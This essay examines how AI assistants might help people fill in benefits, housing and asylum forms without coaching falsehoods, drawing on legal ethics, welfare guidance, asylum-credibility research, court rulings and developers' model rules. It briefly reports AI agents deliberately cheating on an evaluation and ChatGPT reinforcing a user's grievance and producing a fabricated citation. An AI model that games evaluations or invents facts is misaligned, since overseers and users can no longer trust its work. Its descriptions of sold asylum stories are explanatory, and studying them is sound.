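| A lawyer may | A lawyer may not |
|---|---|
| Explain that "I do not recall" is a proper answer if it is true | Tell the witness that the less she recalls, the better |
| Suggest words that make her meaning clearer | Help her testify falsely about a material fact |
| Show her documents to refresh her memory | Give her a memo of invented facts to testify from |
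| Go through the questions she is likely to face | Tell her to play down how often they met to prepare |

Several Model Rules support the right-hand column. Rule 3.4(b) forbids helping a witness testify falsely, and Rule 1.2(d) forbids helping a client do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer may not offer a court evidence she knows is false. If she later learns that important evidence was false, she must take reasonable steps to correct it, which can include telling the court.

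Lawyers have lost their licences for coaching clients to give false accounts. A New Jersey lawyer gave a memo of made-up facts to a client who turned out to be an undercover detective. In New York, a lawyer faced discipline for encouraging a client to misreport where he had slipped and fallen, because the true location would not have supported a claim. The New York case is the closest to gaming a benefits form, since the fall may have been real and the lawyer changed only the location.

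These rules mostly depend on what the lawyer knows, which could tempt her not to find out. But a federal court penalised a law firm for letting a client submit a false affidavit that "no reasonable lawyer would believe", even though the client insisted it was true.

The law is less clear about lawyers who script true testimony. One federal court called it unacceptable to direct a witness to use particular words. But an appeals court overturned the disbarment of two lawyers who had pressed a witness hard over her wording. The court distinguished asking someone to swear to a known falsehood from drafting statements she had not yet discussed. No evidence showed that the testimony was false, and the lawyers had told the witness to read the affidavit carefully before signing. Georgetown Law's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* attributes some of the uncertainty to ambiguous rules and limited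 guidance from the Supreme Court. An AI assistant that drafts a PIP answer does something similar to these lawyers, so it matters a great deal whether the claimant reads and corrects the draft.

Lawyers have much less freedom once testimony begins. A Florida lawyer texted instructions to a witness during a deposition (sworn questioning before trial), and an Arizona lawyer used a video platform's chat to tell a client what to say under cross-examination. Both were suspended. A claimant could now do much the same thing by reading out an AI assistant's replies during a telephone assessment. The assessor would think she was hearing the claimant's own account. A companion who openly helps a claimant remember is different, because the assessor knows who is speaking.

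Lawyers may tell witnesses to answer only the question asked, but this advice should not carry over to benefits forms. It is reasonable in court because an opposing lawyer can ask about whatever the witness left out and can expose a rehearsed answer. No opposing lawyer questions a claimant about a PIP2 form, so an adviser helping with one has reason to be stricter about omissions than a trial lawyer.

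### Explaining the law before hearing the facts

The opinion begins with a scene from the television drama *Deadwood*. Jack McCall has shot Wild Bill Hickok in front of a room full of people. His lawyer never tells him to lie, but asks whether Hickok ever killed one of McCall's relatives, possibly a brother in Abilene. McCall thinks about it, smirks and repeats the words, and the lawyer pats him on the knee and leaves.

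McCall's lawyer suggests a particular fact. A lawyer who only states the law is a harder case. Suppose a disability benefit requires that a person be unable to sit for more than two hours of a working day. A lawyer could ask "How long can you sit?" before or after explaining the rule. Hearing the rule first tells a dishonest client what to say. It may also lead an honest client to guess a little under two hours, since few people have timed themselves.

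But a client who is asked the question before he hears the law may answer "all day" and forget that he lies down every forty minutes, because he doesn't know that the breaks matter. A client who already knew the rule, perhaps because he had claimed before or had a lawyer in the family, would have mentioned them. If the lawyer doesn't explain the law until she has an answer, she may hold her client to a mistake that better-informed people avoid. Rule 1.2(d) also expressly lets lawyers discuss the legal consequences of what a client proposes to do.

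The opinion does not settle the matter. It lets a lawyer tell a witness what other people are expected to say and then go over her own version with that in mind, which could influence her memory at least as much as hearing the law. It also recommends that lawyers continually remind witnesses that they are responsible for giving a true account.

Whether the lawyer is willing to hear an answer that loses the case is a better test than the order of the conversation. McCall's lawyer plainly did not want a client without a dead brother. A lawyer who explains the two-hour rule, asks what the client did last Tuesday hour by hour, and accepts that he sat through a three-hour film is using the law to find the facts. Outsiders can rarely tell these lawyers apart, because both conversations happen in private. In several of the opinion's cases, a memo, a stray text or a recording revealed the misconduct.

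### What welfare advisers tell claimants

Welfare advisers generally explain the rules first. Citizens Advice's *Check how to fill in your claim form* explains what every question on the PIP form means and what to write about, and gives examples of answers people might give. It also tells claimants that PIP depends on how a condition affects them, rather than on which condition they have. Without that advice, someone who thinks a diagnosis is enough could write very little.

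Wolverhampton Council also publishes sample answers. In the one for cooking, a claimant with depression says that most of the time he lacks the motivation to prepare food, that his wife makes all his meals, and that he would need someone to prompt him. He adds that when she went away for a few days, he lived on snacks and takeaways. The answer reflects the legal test, since "most of the time" corresponds to the rule about the majority of days and "prompt" is one of the terms on the scale. But a claimant whose wife has never been away would have to invent that detail, so the sample is useful for showing how specific to be but risky to copy.

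The council suggests that people whose condition varies describe a good day, a bad day and an average one. It lists words for frequency, from "never" and "seldom" to "every day", and for pain, from "mild" to "severe". It also says that claimants can rate their pain from 0 to 10 if they explain that they are using that scale. The council would have no reason to include "seldom" and "mild" if it wanted only high scores.

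Most of this is explaining questions, helping people recall facts and wording those facts clearly. The council comes close to score-led advice when it shapes sample answers around the legal test, but it avoids giving such advice by telling claimants not to exaggerate.

Even so, some of the guide's advice is less safe. It lists sixteen things a claimant might mention about cooking, from the risk of burns to difficulty reading sell-by dates, and a suggestible reader could come to believe that most of them apply to her. It also says that someone who can do a task only with "a degree of pain" should be treated as unable to do it. That overstates the law. Pain is relevant to whether someone can do a task to an acceptable standard, but a slight ache does not settle the question. Finally, the guide warns claimants to avoid contradictions, such as saying that they have difficulty walking but run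 marathons, yet an honest account can contain apparent contradictions. A woman who walks her dog on Mondays and can't leave bed on Tuesdays should explain the difference rather than leave out the walks.

The council also advises people who complete a form for somebody else to say so. Its example names a volunteer and records that he used information the claimant and her husband gave in two telephone interviews. This is partly to protect the claimant. If a man with a severe learning disability submits a form in fluent first-person sentences, an official may conclude that he wrote it and doubt the disability. A form drafted by an AI assistant could mislead an official in the same way, so a short note about how the claimant produced it would be sensible.

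### What housing assessors do

Homebase's *Napa VI-SPDAT Single Adult Facilitation Guide* (2025) is written for staff who conduct the questionnaire in Napa County, California. These assessors help the respondent, but they also produce the score that ranks her against everyone else. Their first duty is to the allocation system, which needs comparable answers.

Assessors using the sample script ask people to answer "as honestly and accurately as possible" so that the service can connect them to the right resources. They also tell people that they can skip questions, and that any programme they are referred to will still verify their eligibility. Assessors can reassure people that alcohol or drug use does not disqualify them from services, which would help the woman in the shelter decide whether to be frank.

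Much of the guide explains questions so that people can report their needs more easily. One question is whether the person can get to a bathroom when she needs it. The guide points out that a day centre's bathroom is available only during opening hours, so someone who uses it may still need to answer no. It suggests naming common conditions such as depression to people who struggle to identify their own. For questions about the past six months, it recommends marking the start of the period with a date such as Valentine's Day.

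A private adviser might offer the same explanations, but they are fairer coming from an assessor because everyone who takes the questionnaire is supposed to have access to them. However, the guide lets assessors change the wording and choose their own examples, so some respondents will get more help than others.

As in Santa Clara County, an assessor may remind clients of information they gave earlier but must record the answer they choose to give. In the guide's example, a man mentioned multiple sclerosis when he entered the shelter. The assessor reminds him of this, reads him the question about health conditions and asks how he would like to answer.

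Napa also lets a provider (an organisation working with the client) request a score revision if it finds evidence of a vulnerability that was unavailable at the time of the assessment and would substantially change the person's priority. A committee decides by majority vote. The guide says a change from 3 to 4 would make little difference, but a change from 7 to 13 might, because permanent supportive housing normally requires a score of at least 10.

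The request needs documents from a third party, such as a hospital or a caseworker other than the one making the request. This is a neat way to let one worker argue for the client while someone else confirms the facts. However, the policy covers only newly discovered vulnerabilities and, like Santa Clara's rules, offers no way to lower a score that was too high.

### Which role does an AI assistant resemble?

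The three roles differ in ways that matter for an assistant:

| | Lawyer | Welfare adviser | Housing assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works mainly for | The client, within duties to the court | The claimant | The system that allocates housing |
| Knows the client from | Interviews, documents and other witnesses | Usually an interview and some letters | The interview, sometimes shelter records or past contact |
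| On discovering a false answer | Must correct important false evidence given to a court | Should not repeat it; the guides describe no duty to report it | May question it but must record the client's answer |
| Possible sanctions | Court penalties, suspension, disbarment | Dismissal; prosecution for knowingly making a false claim | Mainly discipline by an employer |

An assistant is most like the welfare adviser, because it helps with a form that the user will sign and submit. It does not appear before a tribunal, so it has no direct equivalent of a lawyer's duty to correct the record, though it can refuse to repeat a statement the user has admitted is false. It should not act like an assessor either, because an assessor's job is to record answers, including ones she doubts, whereas an assistant drafting such an answer would be helping to produce it.

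The comparison with human advisers is limited because an assistant can observe less. A caseworker may notice that a client who says he "manages" can't open the door, and she can telephone his daughter. An assistant usually has only what the user types and any documents he uploads, so it should be more careful than a human adviser about filling gaps in his account. It also has less reason to be suspicious of him, since it can infer almost nothing about whether his story is true from a lack of evidence in a chat.

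Welfare advisers also serve competing applicants. A charity in a small town may help several people who want the same council flat, and nobody expects it to help only one of them. A lawyer would have to consider whether their interests conflicted before representing two of them. An AI assistant serves far more rivals, normally without knowing who they are, so it can't ask for their consent or send one to another firm. This is another reason to treat its replies as a policy.

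### Are the conversations private?

Attorney-client privilege generally keeps a person's confidential requests to a lawyer for legal advice out of evidence. In 2026, American courts began deciding how far similar protection extends to conversations with chatbots.

*United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal ruling in New York, concerned an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Bradley Heppner had used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence, though his lawyers had not suggested it. Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them because Claude is not a lawyer, and privilege depends on a relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. Anthropic's privacy policy also allowed the company to disclose users' data, and Claude disclaimed giving legal advice. The result might have been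 different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

The ruling also denied the separate protection for "work product", meaning material prepared for litigation. Other courts have been more generous. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports that a federal court in Michigan protected the AI materials of someone representing themselves, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons" and using one does not disclose anything to an opponent. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports a Texas ruling that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations can qualify too.

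The following day, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for the ChatGPT records of a man representing himself in a business dispute, in *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026). The judge followed a federal court in Colorado, which had held that people can reasonably expect some privacy when using these tools even though a company stores their data. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes the federal decisions as an emerging split.

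Heppner's critics worry about people who can't afford a lawyer. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that the ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They have a point, since someone who fears that her words will be used against her may hide facts an adviser needs. But the more protective rulings do little for most applicants for benefits or housing, because they cover preparation for litigation, and a person filling in a first claim form is not usually preparing for a court case. Someone appealing a refusal has a better argument for protection.

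Legal privilege doesn't give human advisers a clear advantage over AI, because most welfare advisers aren't lawyers. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court declined to extend privilege for legal advice to accountants advising on tax, and it presumably doesn't cover a charity's benefits adviser either. Napa's guide warns assessors that sensitive information in case files could be subpoenaed, and recommends not recording immigration status. But an adviser may keep only brief notes, while a chatbot may keep the whole conversation. If a claimant types that he needs help two days a week and asks for an answer saying five, the transcript would be strong evidence of fraud. It could help to show good faith if he asks what "safely" means and corrects a draft that overstated his difficulties.

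### Does an assistant need a licence?

Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed people. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes one of the first cases to test whether those restrictions apply to chatbots. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with her employer's insurer, and a year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. According to the insurer, she uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it said she had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to make more than 60 filings, which contained one fabricated citation.

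Nippon sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence in Illinois, interfering with the settlement and assisting an abuse of the courts. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT "encouraged and reinforced" her wish to challenge the agreement, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge to end the case in May 2026, arguing that users are responsible for misuse. The case was still pending in October.

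Kalish thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law, because the exemption for people who represent themselves covers nobody else. He also notes that Nippon relied on a statute written for unlicensed individuals, although Illinois also has a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services. A ruling for OpenAI might therefore leave the 1917 statute untested.

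The case against OpenAI probably matters less for help with forms. The US Social Security Administration lets people who are not lawyers represent disability claimants, and nobody needs a licence to give benefits advice in England. Explaining a question on the PIP2 is also very different from drafting motions to undo a settlement. Licensing laws mostly protect clients from incompetent advisers, as an Illinois court said in 1841, so even a ruling against OpenAI would give little guidance on when an assistant may help with a doubtful answer.

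In its defence, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts text and cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to assist in wrongdoing. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, and cites the company's own description of AI agents "knowing" facts and deliberately cheating on an evaluation. The rules for lawyers depend heavily on what the lawyer knows, so they would place few limits on an adviser that could never know anything. A rule for assistants can avoid this dispute by referring to what the user has written rather than what the assistant knows. If the man with arthritis writes that his daughter helps four days a week, the assistant can check that the draft gives the same number.

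## What is different about asylum claims?

The man with arthritis can back up his PIP form with a prescription or a statement from his daughter. Someone who fled the police overnight may have nothing but his own account. He has to give it several times, often through an interpreter, to officials who may suspect somebody taught it to him. An assistant that rewrites his account changes the main evidence in his case, so it can do serious harm even if he never meant to lie.

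### Who counts as a refugee

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there, and who can't rely on that country for protection or is too afraid to. The persecution must be because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Herlihy's *Psychological evidence and asylum decision making* says officials have to assess whether a claimant's account fits what they know about the country and whether they believe it.

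An asylum claim depends on the reason for the persecution as well as its severity. Suppose police twice detained and beat a teacher. When asked why he left his country, he says that the police were brutal and he lost his job. He doesn't mention that both arrests followed meetings of an opposition party, because that is obvious to him. An adviser who asks "Why did they choose you?" may bring out the fact that makes him a refugee. As with the word "can" on the PIP form, an honest applicant who doesn't know the test may leave out the most important fact.

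Asylum applicants in the UK normally have two interviews. At the screening interview, an official records who they are, how they travelled and, briefly, why they are claiming. The second covers their account in detail. The burden of proof is on the applicant. Big Issue's *Is pretending to be gay an easy route to claim asylum?* reports that the Home Office refused more than half of claims at the initial stage in 2025. Applicants can usually appeal to an independent tribunal, but Amnesty UK warns that the government's Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions (linked from Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*).

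In the United States, people facing fast-track deportation must first pass the credible fear interview. Those who pass usually then make their full claim to an immigration judge. Others apply directly to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), whose asylum officers interview them. Applicants also complete a long form and often add a written declaration. By the end, the teacher may have told his story to two officials, a lawyer, a doctor and a judge, and anyone who doubts him can compare the versions.

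### How officials decide whom to believe

Officials look for an account that is consistent, detailed and plausible. *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research, cites a study of Swedish migration officials whose most common rule of thumb was to look for contradictions between accounts given on different occasions. US law allows judges to count an inconsistency against an applicant even if it isn't central to the claim.

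In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) tested this rule on people who had no obvious reason to lie. They recruited 27 Kosovan and 16 Bosnian refugees whom the UK had admitted under United Nations group programmes, so none had needed to tell their story to get protection. One researcher interviewed each refugee twice, three to 32 weeks apart. Both times she asked the same 15 questions about a traumatic event and similar questions about an ordinary one. The refugees also rated each detail as central or peripheral to their experience.

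Four Bosnians dropped out after the first interview. The other 39 people all gave accounts that differed between interviews. The number of discrepancies averaged 32% of the number of details in the first account, with individual rates from 1% to 65%. One man first said that military police had "slapped around" his group, and later that the police had "badly beaten" them. The researchers suggest that the man may simply have been in a different mood, though an asylum officer might have called the change exaggeration.

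Peripheral details changed more often than central ones. Among refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, those who waited longer between interviews had more discrepancies, with a correlation of 0.70. The other refugees showed no such pattern. This could matter a great deal on appeal, since British asylum appeals were taking nearly 50 weeks on average in 2025, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

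The study was small. It also counted new information as a discrepancy, so 32% is not a rate of outright contradiction. The researchers hadn't predicted the effect of delay and acknowledge that it could be a chance finding. The study is good evidence that honest people's accounts change, but it had no comparison group of liars, so it can't show how well consistency separates honest people from dishonest ones.

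Refusing applicants who contradict themselves can be a poor rule even if liars contradict themselves more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 applicants are truthful and 20 have made up their stories. An important detail changes in the accounts of 30% of the truthful applicants (24 people) and half of the liars (10 people). An officer who refuses everyone with a changed detail refuses 34 people, 24 of whom were telling the truth. If the liars then rehearse until only two of them slip, the officer refuses 26 people, including the same 24 truthful applicants.

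Detail is an unreliable sign too. *Untested assumptions* reports that asylum seekers with post-traumatic stress and depression tend to have more general memories. Someone might remember that guards "used to beat us" but be unable to describe a particular night. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*, a review of clinicians' reports, describes a 75-year-old Congolese woman who recounted events as if they had all happened within a few months, though her affidavit had spread them over several years.

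Shame can also keep people from giving a full account. *Refugee blues* found that people with a history of sexual violence reported more difficulty disclosing personal information in Home Office interviews. British professionals interviewed for *The texture of narrative dilemmas* said that clients sometimes revealed traumatic events only gradually, as trust grew, or after they had permission to stay. This kind of under-claiming is harder to correct than on a PIP form, where a claimant who forgot to mention his daughter's help can usually add it later. British asylum guidelines at the time of the memory study warned that "the addition of new claims of mistreatment may affect credibility", so a woman who first mentions a rape at her appeal may seem to be embellishing her story.

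Whether a claim seems plausible depends on what the official expects. Haider (2026), a doctoral researcher, argues that in claims based on sexual orientation, which often have no outside evidence, officials expect a familiar story of shame, concealment and gradual self-recognition. A coached applicant can learn that story, while a gay man from a place where nobody names such feelings may not have one to tell. Haider does not measure how often this happens. If he is right, stricter questioning along the same lines could make the problem worse, because coaches would learn more exactly what applicants need to say.

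### What a lawyer adds

A good lawyer can find out why an applicant was arrested when their account doesn't say, look for evidence about their country, and get a doctor to examine their scars. In American immigration courts, applicants with lawyers have long won asylum much more often than those without. But this gap probably overstates how much lawyers help, because they tend to choose stronger cases.

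Suppose 100 applicants have strong claims that succeed 60% of the time, and another 100 have weak claims that succeed 10% of the time, with or without a lawyer. Lawyers take 80 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones. Half of their clients win, compared with a fifth of the applicants without lawyers, even though the lawyers made no difference. Real lawyers surely make some difference, but the raw gap in success rates can't show how much.

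Many applicants can't get a solicitor. Rifath, Garcia Rodriguez and Hoellerer, in *Legal aid for asylum seekers is hard to come by*, argue that the shortage lets criminal advisers take advantage. The Law Centres Network's *The BBC investigation, the broken asylum system* (2026) says people often reach its free, regulated advisers only by chance, through a food bank volunteer or a stranger. For these people, the realistic alternative to an AI assistant may be someone who sells asylum stories rather than a solicitor.

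The UK also regulates immigration advice more strictly than benefits advice. Big Issue reports the arrest of a woman suspected of breaking section 91 of the Immigration and Asylum Act by offering immigration services. It is unclear how that law would apply to the developer of an AI assistant, but a developer has more reason to worry about it when its assistant helps with an asylum claim than when the assistant explains a PIP question.

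### Stories for sale

The best-known American case of organised asylum fraud is Operation Fiction Writer, which authorities announced in New York in 2012. Christianity Today reported that prosecutors had charged employees of at least ten law firms. According to court documents, many of the firms' Chinese clients had not been persecuted, and "story writers" made up stories for them. A church employee charged a fee to teach some of them the basics of Christianity before their interviews.

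WHYY's *Thousands could be deported as government targets asylum mills’ clients* reports that 30 lawyers, paralegals and interpreters were arrested. The government said those convicted had helped more than 3,500 immigrants win asylum. Authorities accused them of reusing boilerplate stories of persecution, fabricating documents and coaching clients to memorise false details. Checking for consistency offers little protection against this kind of fraud, because someone reciting a memorised story can repeat it more exactly than someone trying to remember a beating.

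Officials had believed the clients, but years later the government began reviewing their cases. NPR's *Episode 867* (2018) reported that as many as 13,000 people were at risk of deportation. According to the ABA Journal, that total included relatives whose status depended on a client's. A translator who had helped prosecutors with the original investigation went into hiding because he didn't want to help deport the clients, whom he considered victims of the firms.

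Some of these firms' clients may have been refugees with genuine claims who let a firm replace their own stories with ones it thought would be more convincing. The review would then have put them in danger because of lies they didn't need to tell.

Chinese asylum petitions fell from 10,481 in 2011 to 1,757 in 2015, according to The Washington Times (2016). The prosecutions may have stopped many false claims, but they may also have frightened off people with true ones, and the totals don't show how many of each there were.

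Similar businesses have kept appearing. A husband and wife who practised immigration law in Brooklyn prepared false affidavits and coached clients to lie under oath. The judge sentenced her to two years in prison and him to six months (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Brooklyn Attorneys Sentenced For Asylum Fraud Scheme*). In South Korea, officials referred a broker and ten alleged accomplices to prosecutors in July 2026 over fake asylum applications (The Korea Times, *Broker referred to prosecution over fake asylum applications for Vietnamese nationals*, 2026).

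In Britain, a BBC investigation in April 2026 found advisers charging thousands of pounds to help migrants pose as gay. The Law Society of Ireland's *‘Sham lawyers’ in sights of British home secretary* (2026) lists staged photographs, letters of support and medical documents among the false evidence. Arrests followed, and Wetherill's *Arrests made in Home Office raid on fake gay asylum evidence group* (2026) reports that a Home Office raid in London in October led to more arrests over the alleged sale of staged photos and documents for up to £4,500.

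The investigation shows that coached fraud exists, but not that it is common. Big Issue reports that claims based on sexuality make up 2–3% of asylum applications, about 2,000 in 2023, and that there is no evidence of widespread fraud among them. But successful fraud is hard to count, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that fraud is rare.

### The price of a false claim

Someone who knowingly files a fabricated asylum claim in the United States risks prosecution, deportation and a permanent bar on immigration benefits. British law also makes it a crime to use deception to seek permission to stay. A PIP claimant who invents a burn may have to repay the money and could face prosecution, but would not normally have to leave the country. Even someone who believes it can be right to deceive an unjust system has reason to hesitate before advising an asylum seeker to do it.

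The US government is now pursuing advisers more aggressively. Newsroom America's *DHS Highlights Asylum Fraud Prosecutions, Warns Fraudsters Face Felony Charges* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Department of Homeland Security directed its lawyers to use penalties for document fraud more often, including against immigration lawyers. It also describes a sham firm in Florida that filed boilerplate claims without its clients' knowledge and locked them out of their USCIS accounts, so those clients could have to explain stories they had never read.

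Repeated wording across asylum declarations can itself lead officials to suspect fraud. In July 2026, immigration authorities proposed fining a New York lawyer $470,584 over 118 documents in 54 cases. *ICE seeks nearly $500K fine against immigration lawyer* (Mizell and Miller, 2026) reports that officials described the asylum declarations as "identical or nearly identical in language and substance". The lawyer can respond before any penalty becomes final.

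But honest accounts may also resemble each other. Two members of a congregation that police raided ought to tell similar stories about that night. If the first went to a firm that is later found to have sold the same story to fifty other people, the second may have trouble getting anyone to believe her. A false asylum claim therefore harms other applicants more directly than a false PIP claim does. Asylum has no fixed number of places, but inventing a story of persecution reduces the trust that people with the same true story depend on.

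Publicity about abuse spreads suspicion further. Klinke (2026), in *Looking Beyond Stereotypes*, warns that attention to isolated cases of abuse can misrepresent how claims based on sexuality are assessed. Bayliss (2026), in *Why can’t the Home Office stop asylum fraud?*, reports a broader suspicion, an unnamed official's estimate that only 1% of British asylum claims are genuine. That is one person's guess, and the Home Office accepts a much higher share of claims, but an applicant could be interviewed by someone who believes it.

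### When an assistant writes the account

An AI assistant could produce boilerplate even if no one intends fraud. If thousands of applicants ask the same model to improve their declarations, many of the declarations will probably share some phrases. The two members of the congregation might then submit statements that match in wording as well as in substance, and an official who had just read about the New York lawyer could reasonably question the similarity.

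A polished declaration can also hurt an asylum applicant. If it is fluent and carefully ordered but the interview is halting and jumbled, the applicant may seem to be reciting someone else's story. PIP assessors may compare claimants' forms with their spoken answers too, but claimants can often support their answers with medical evidence.

Invented detail is worse. Suppose the teacher writes, "They came at night and took me," and asks an assistant to make his statement more vivid. The assistant drafts, "At about 3 a.m. three officers broke down my door." He is tired and that sounds roughly right, so he signs it. At the interview he says that there were two officers and that his brother let them in. The assistant has created two discrepancies in a true story. He could also come to remember the broken door, since Herlihy and colleagues note that later discussion and the wording of questions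 can change the details people give.

Translation can introduce errors, most obviously in dates, that an official may notice but an applicant who can't read English will not. The Iranian year begins in March, so the tenth month of 1402 ran from December 2023 to January 2024. If an assistant translates "the tenth month of 1402" as October 2023, it places an arrest two months too early, perhaps before the protest that led to it.

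In October 2026, a British tribunal came across an AI translation in the case of a man appealing against the refusal of his protection claim (Lee, 2026, *AA v SOSHD*). A witness had written a letter saying that he knew the man from political activity in Egypt and that he was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. The judge noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", which looked like a chatbot's offer of further help.

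The witness first told the judge that someone helped him write the letter and that his daughter translated it. When the judge asked about AI, he said he had written it himself in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge found it unfortunate that the tribunal had to discover this, since the man's solicitors had filed the letter.

The Home Office objected that the witness had gone further than the appellant himself in describing the appellant's political involvement. It did not argue that the translation made the letter less reliable. So the case doesn't suggest that tribunals will reject evidence because somebody used ChatGPT to translate it, though one decision at this level doesn't bind other judges. But it shows that an innocent use of AI can lead to awkward questions about who wrote what. The witness would have been in a better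 position if the letter had come with the Arabic original and a line explaining how he had translated it.

### When the Home Office summarises the interview

The Home Office uses language models too. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, describes two tools built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One helps caseworkers search for policy information about applicants' countries. The other, Asylum Case Summarisation, summarises interview transcripts, and all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026. Johari (2026) points out that a tool like this writes a new version of the testimony rather than just retrieving parts of it.

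The pilot collected data on 334 cases in which caseworkers had the tool and 95 in which they did not, according to Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or had missing information. Later checks, which the Electronic Immigration Network also reports, gave these results:

| Check on summaries, April to July 2026 | Number |
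|---|---|
| Estimated cases processed | about 70,000 |
| Summaries that specialists checked | 203 (about 0.3%) |
| Failed the first check | 45 (22%) |
| Went to a second check | 56 |
| Failed the second check | 30 |

Open Rights Group concludes that the tool is doing significantly worse than in the pilot. That may be true, but the Home Office may have used a different standard each time. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate on the first check would probably be between 17% and 28%. If specialists picked cases that looked doubtful, the true rate could be lower.

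The figure could also understate how many summaries are bad. According to the Home Office's explanation of the marking, quoted in Illingworth (2026), *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting oriented in the case or score it two or below for consistency. They also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a bad score for that does not make it fail. An accurate summary could therefore pass even if it left out why the police arrested the teacher.

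The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy information. It also said the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while deciding what to inspect next year.

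If caseworkers read the whole transcript carefully, they should catch many of the errors. But Illingworth notes that the tool's main benefit in the pilot was to cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing each transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%. Perhaps they read more efficiently once they knew the outline, but they may also have skimmed. The pilot version also did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, which made statements harder to check.

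Applicants can do little about this. The Home Office doesn't show them the summary or tell them that it used AI, but it does let them correct the record of their interview. If a helper goes through that record with the teacher and notices that the interpreter left out the party meetings, the teacher can ask for them to be added, and the caseworker may then find them even if the summary misses them.

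### Safer and riskier kinds of help

Explaining the process is at least as safe for asylum claims as for benefits forms, and probably more valuable. The teacher needs to know that the reason for his arrest matters, that the two interviews have different purposes, and that "I don't remember the date" is a better answer than a guess. A survivor of sexual violence needs to know that leaving out the violence now could make officials less likely to believe her later. An assistant can explain all of this without altering their accounts.

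Helping people remember is riskier for asylum claims than for PIP, because the teacher can't go back to the police station to check a memory the way the man with arthritis can watch himself cook tonight. Asking "What happened next?" is much safer than listing things that police often do to prisoners. Detailed questions about torture may also distress someone who is alone with a phone, so a trained person should ask them where one is available.

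The greatest difference is in how much an assistant should help with wording. On a PIP form, turning "I manage" into a clear description is among the most useful things it can do. An asylum applicant will have to defend every word in person, perhaps years later, so a plain statement in their own words and language is usually better than an eloquent one. The assistant can correct spelling but should not add description for effect.

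Advice on how to score well is also more dangerous in asylum claims. PIP's scale is part of the legal test, so a claimant who learns it is learning the law. Asylum has no such scale, and the nearest equivalent is advice about which stories officials tend to believe. That advice helps people who can perform the expected story, and it could tempt a real refugee to replace his unusual history with a more familiar one. An assistant can explain the five grounds for protection without describing what a convincing applicant sounds like.

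Checking documents against one another falls somewhere in between. An assistant could quickly find that the teacher's form gives March for his second arrest while his interview record gives May, and telling him before an official does would be kind. But the assistant can't determine which month is right, and it shouldn't make the two match just to remove the discrepancy. If he realises he confused the two arrests, he should correct the mistake openly and explain how he made it. If he still isn't sure, he should say so.

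## What do AI developers' published rules say?

Whether an assistant would make the teacher's two dates match depends partly on how its developer has told it to behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its GPT models should behave, and issued a new version on 29 October 2026. In January 2026, Anthropic published Claude's constitution, which describes the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models.

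Both documents describe the developer's aims. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests to measure how well the models follow it.

The constitution has no example about a benefits form, a housing questionnaire or an asylum interview. The closest example in the October 2025 Spec is about an insurance claim. Readers have to work out almost everything else from general rules.

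### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI ranks instructions by source. Root rules come first, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them. Developers, who build products on GPT, outrank users. Guidelines, the lowest level, are defaults that give way as soon as the context shows that the user wants something else. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news site's comparison of the new Model Spec with the August version, reports that OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at this lowest level to avoid being overprotective.

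If a charity builds a PIP helper on GPT and tells it to explain questions but leave drafting to human advisers, a claimant who asks for a draft should not get one, because the charity's instructions take priority over the claimant's. A claims company might tell its helper to get every client to twelve points by any means, but that instruction would conflict with the Root rules. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) used these rules mainly for prohibitions, including on conduct that could break the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new version puts more emphasis on legal violations in these rules.

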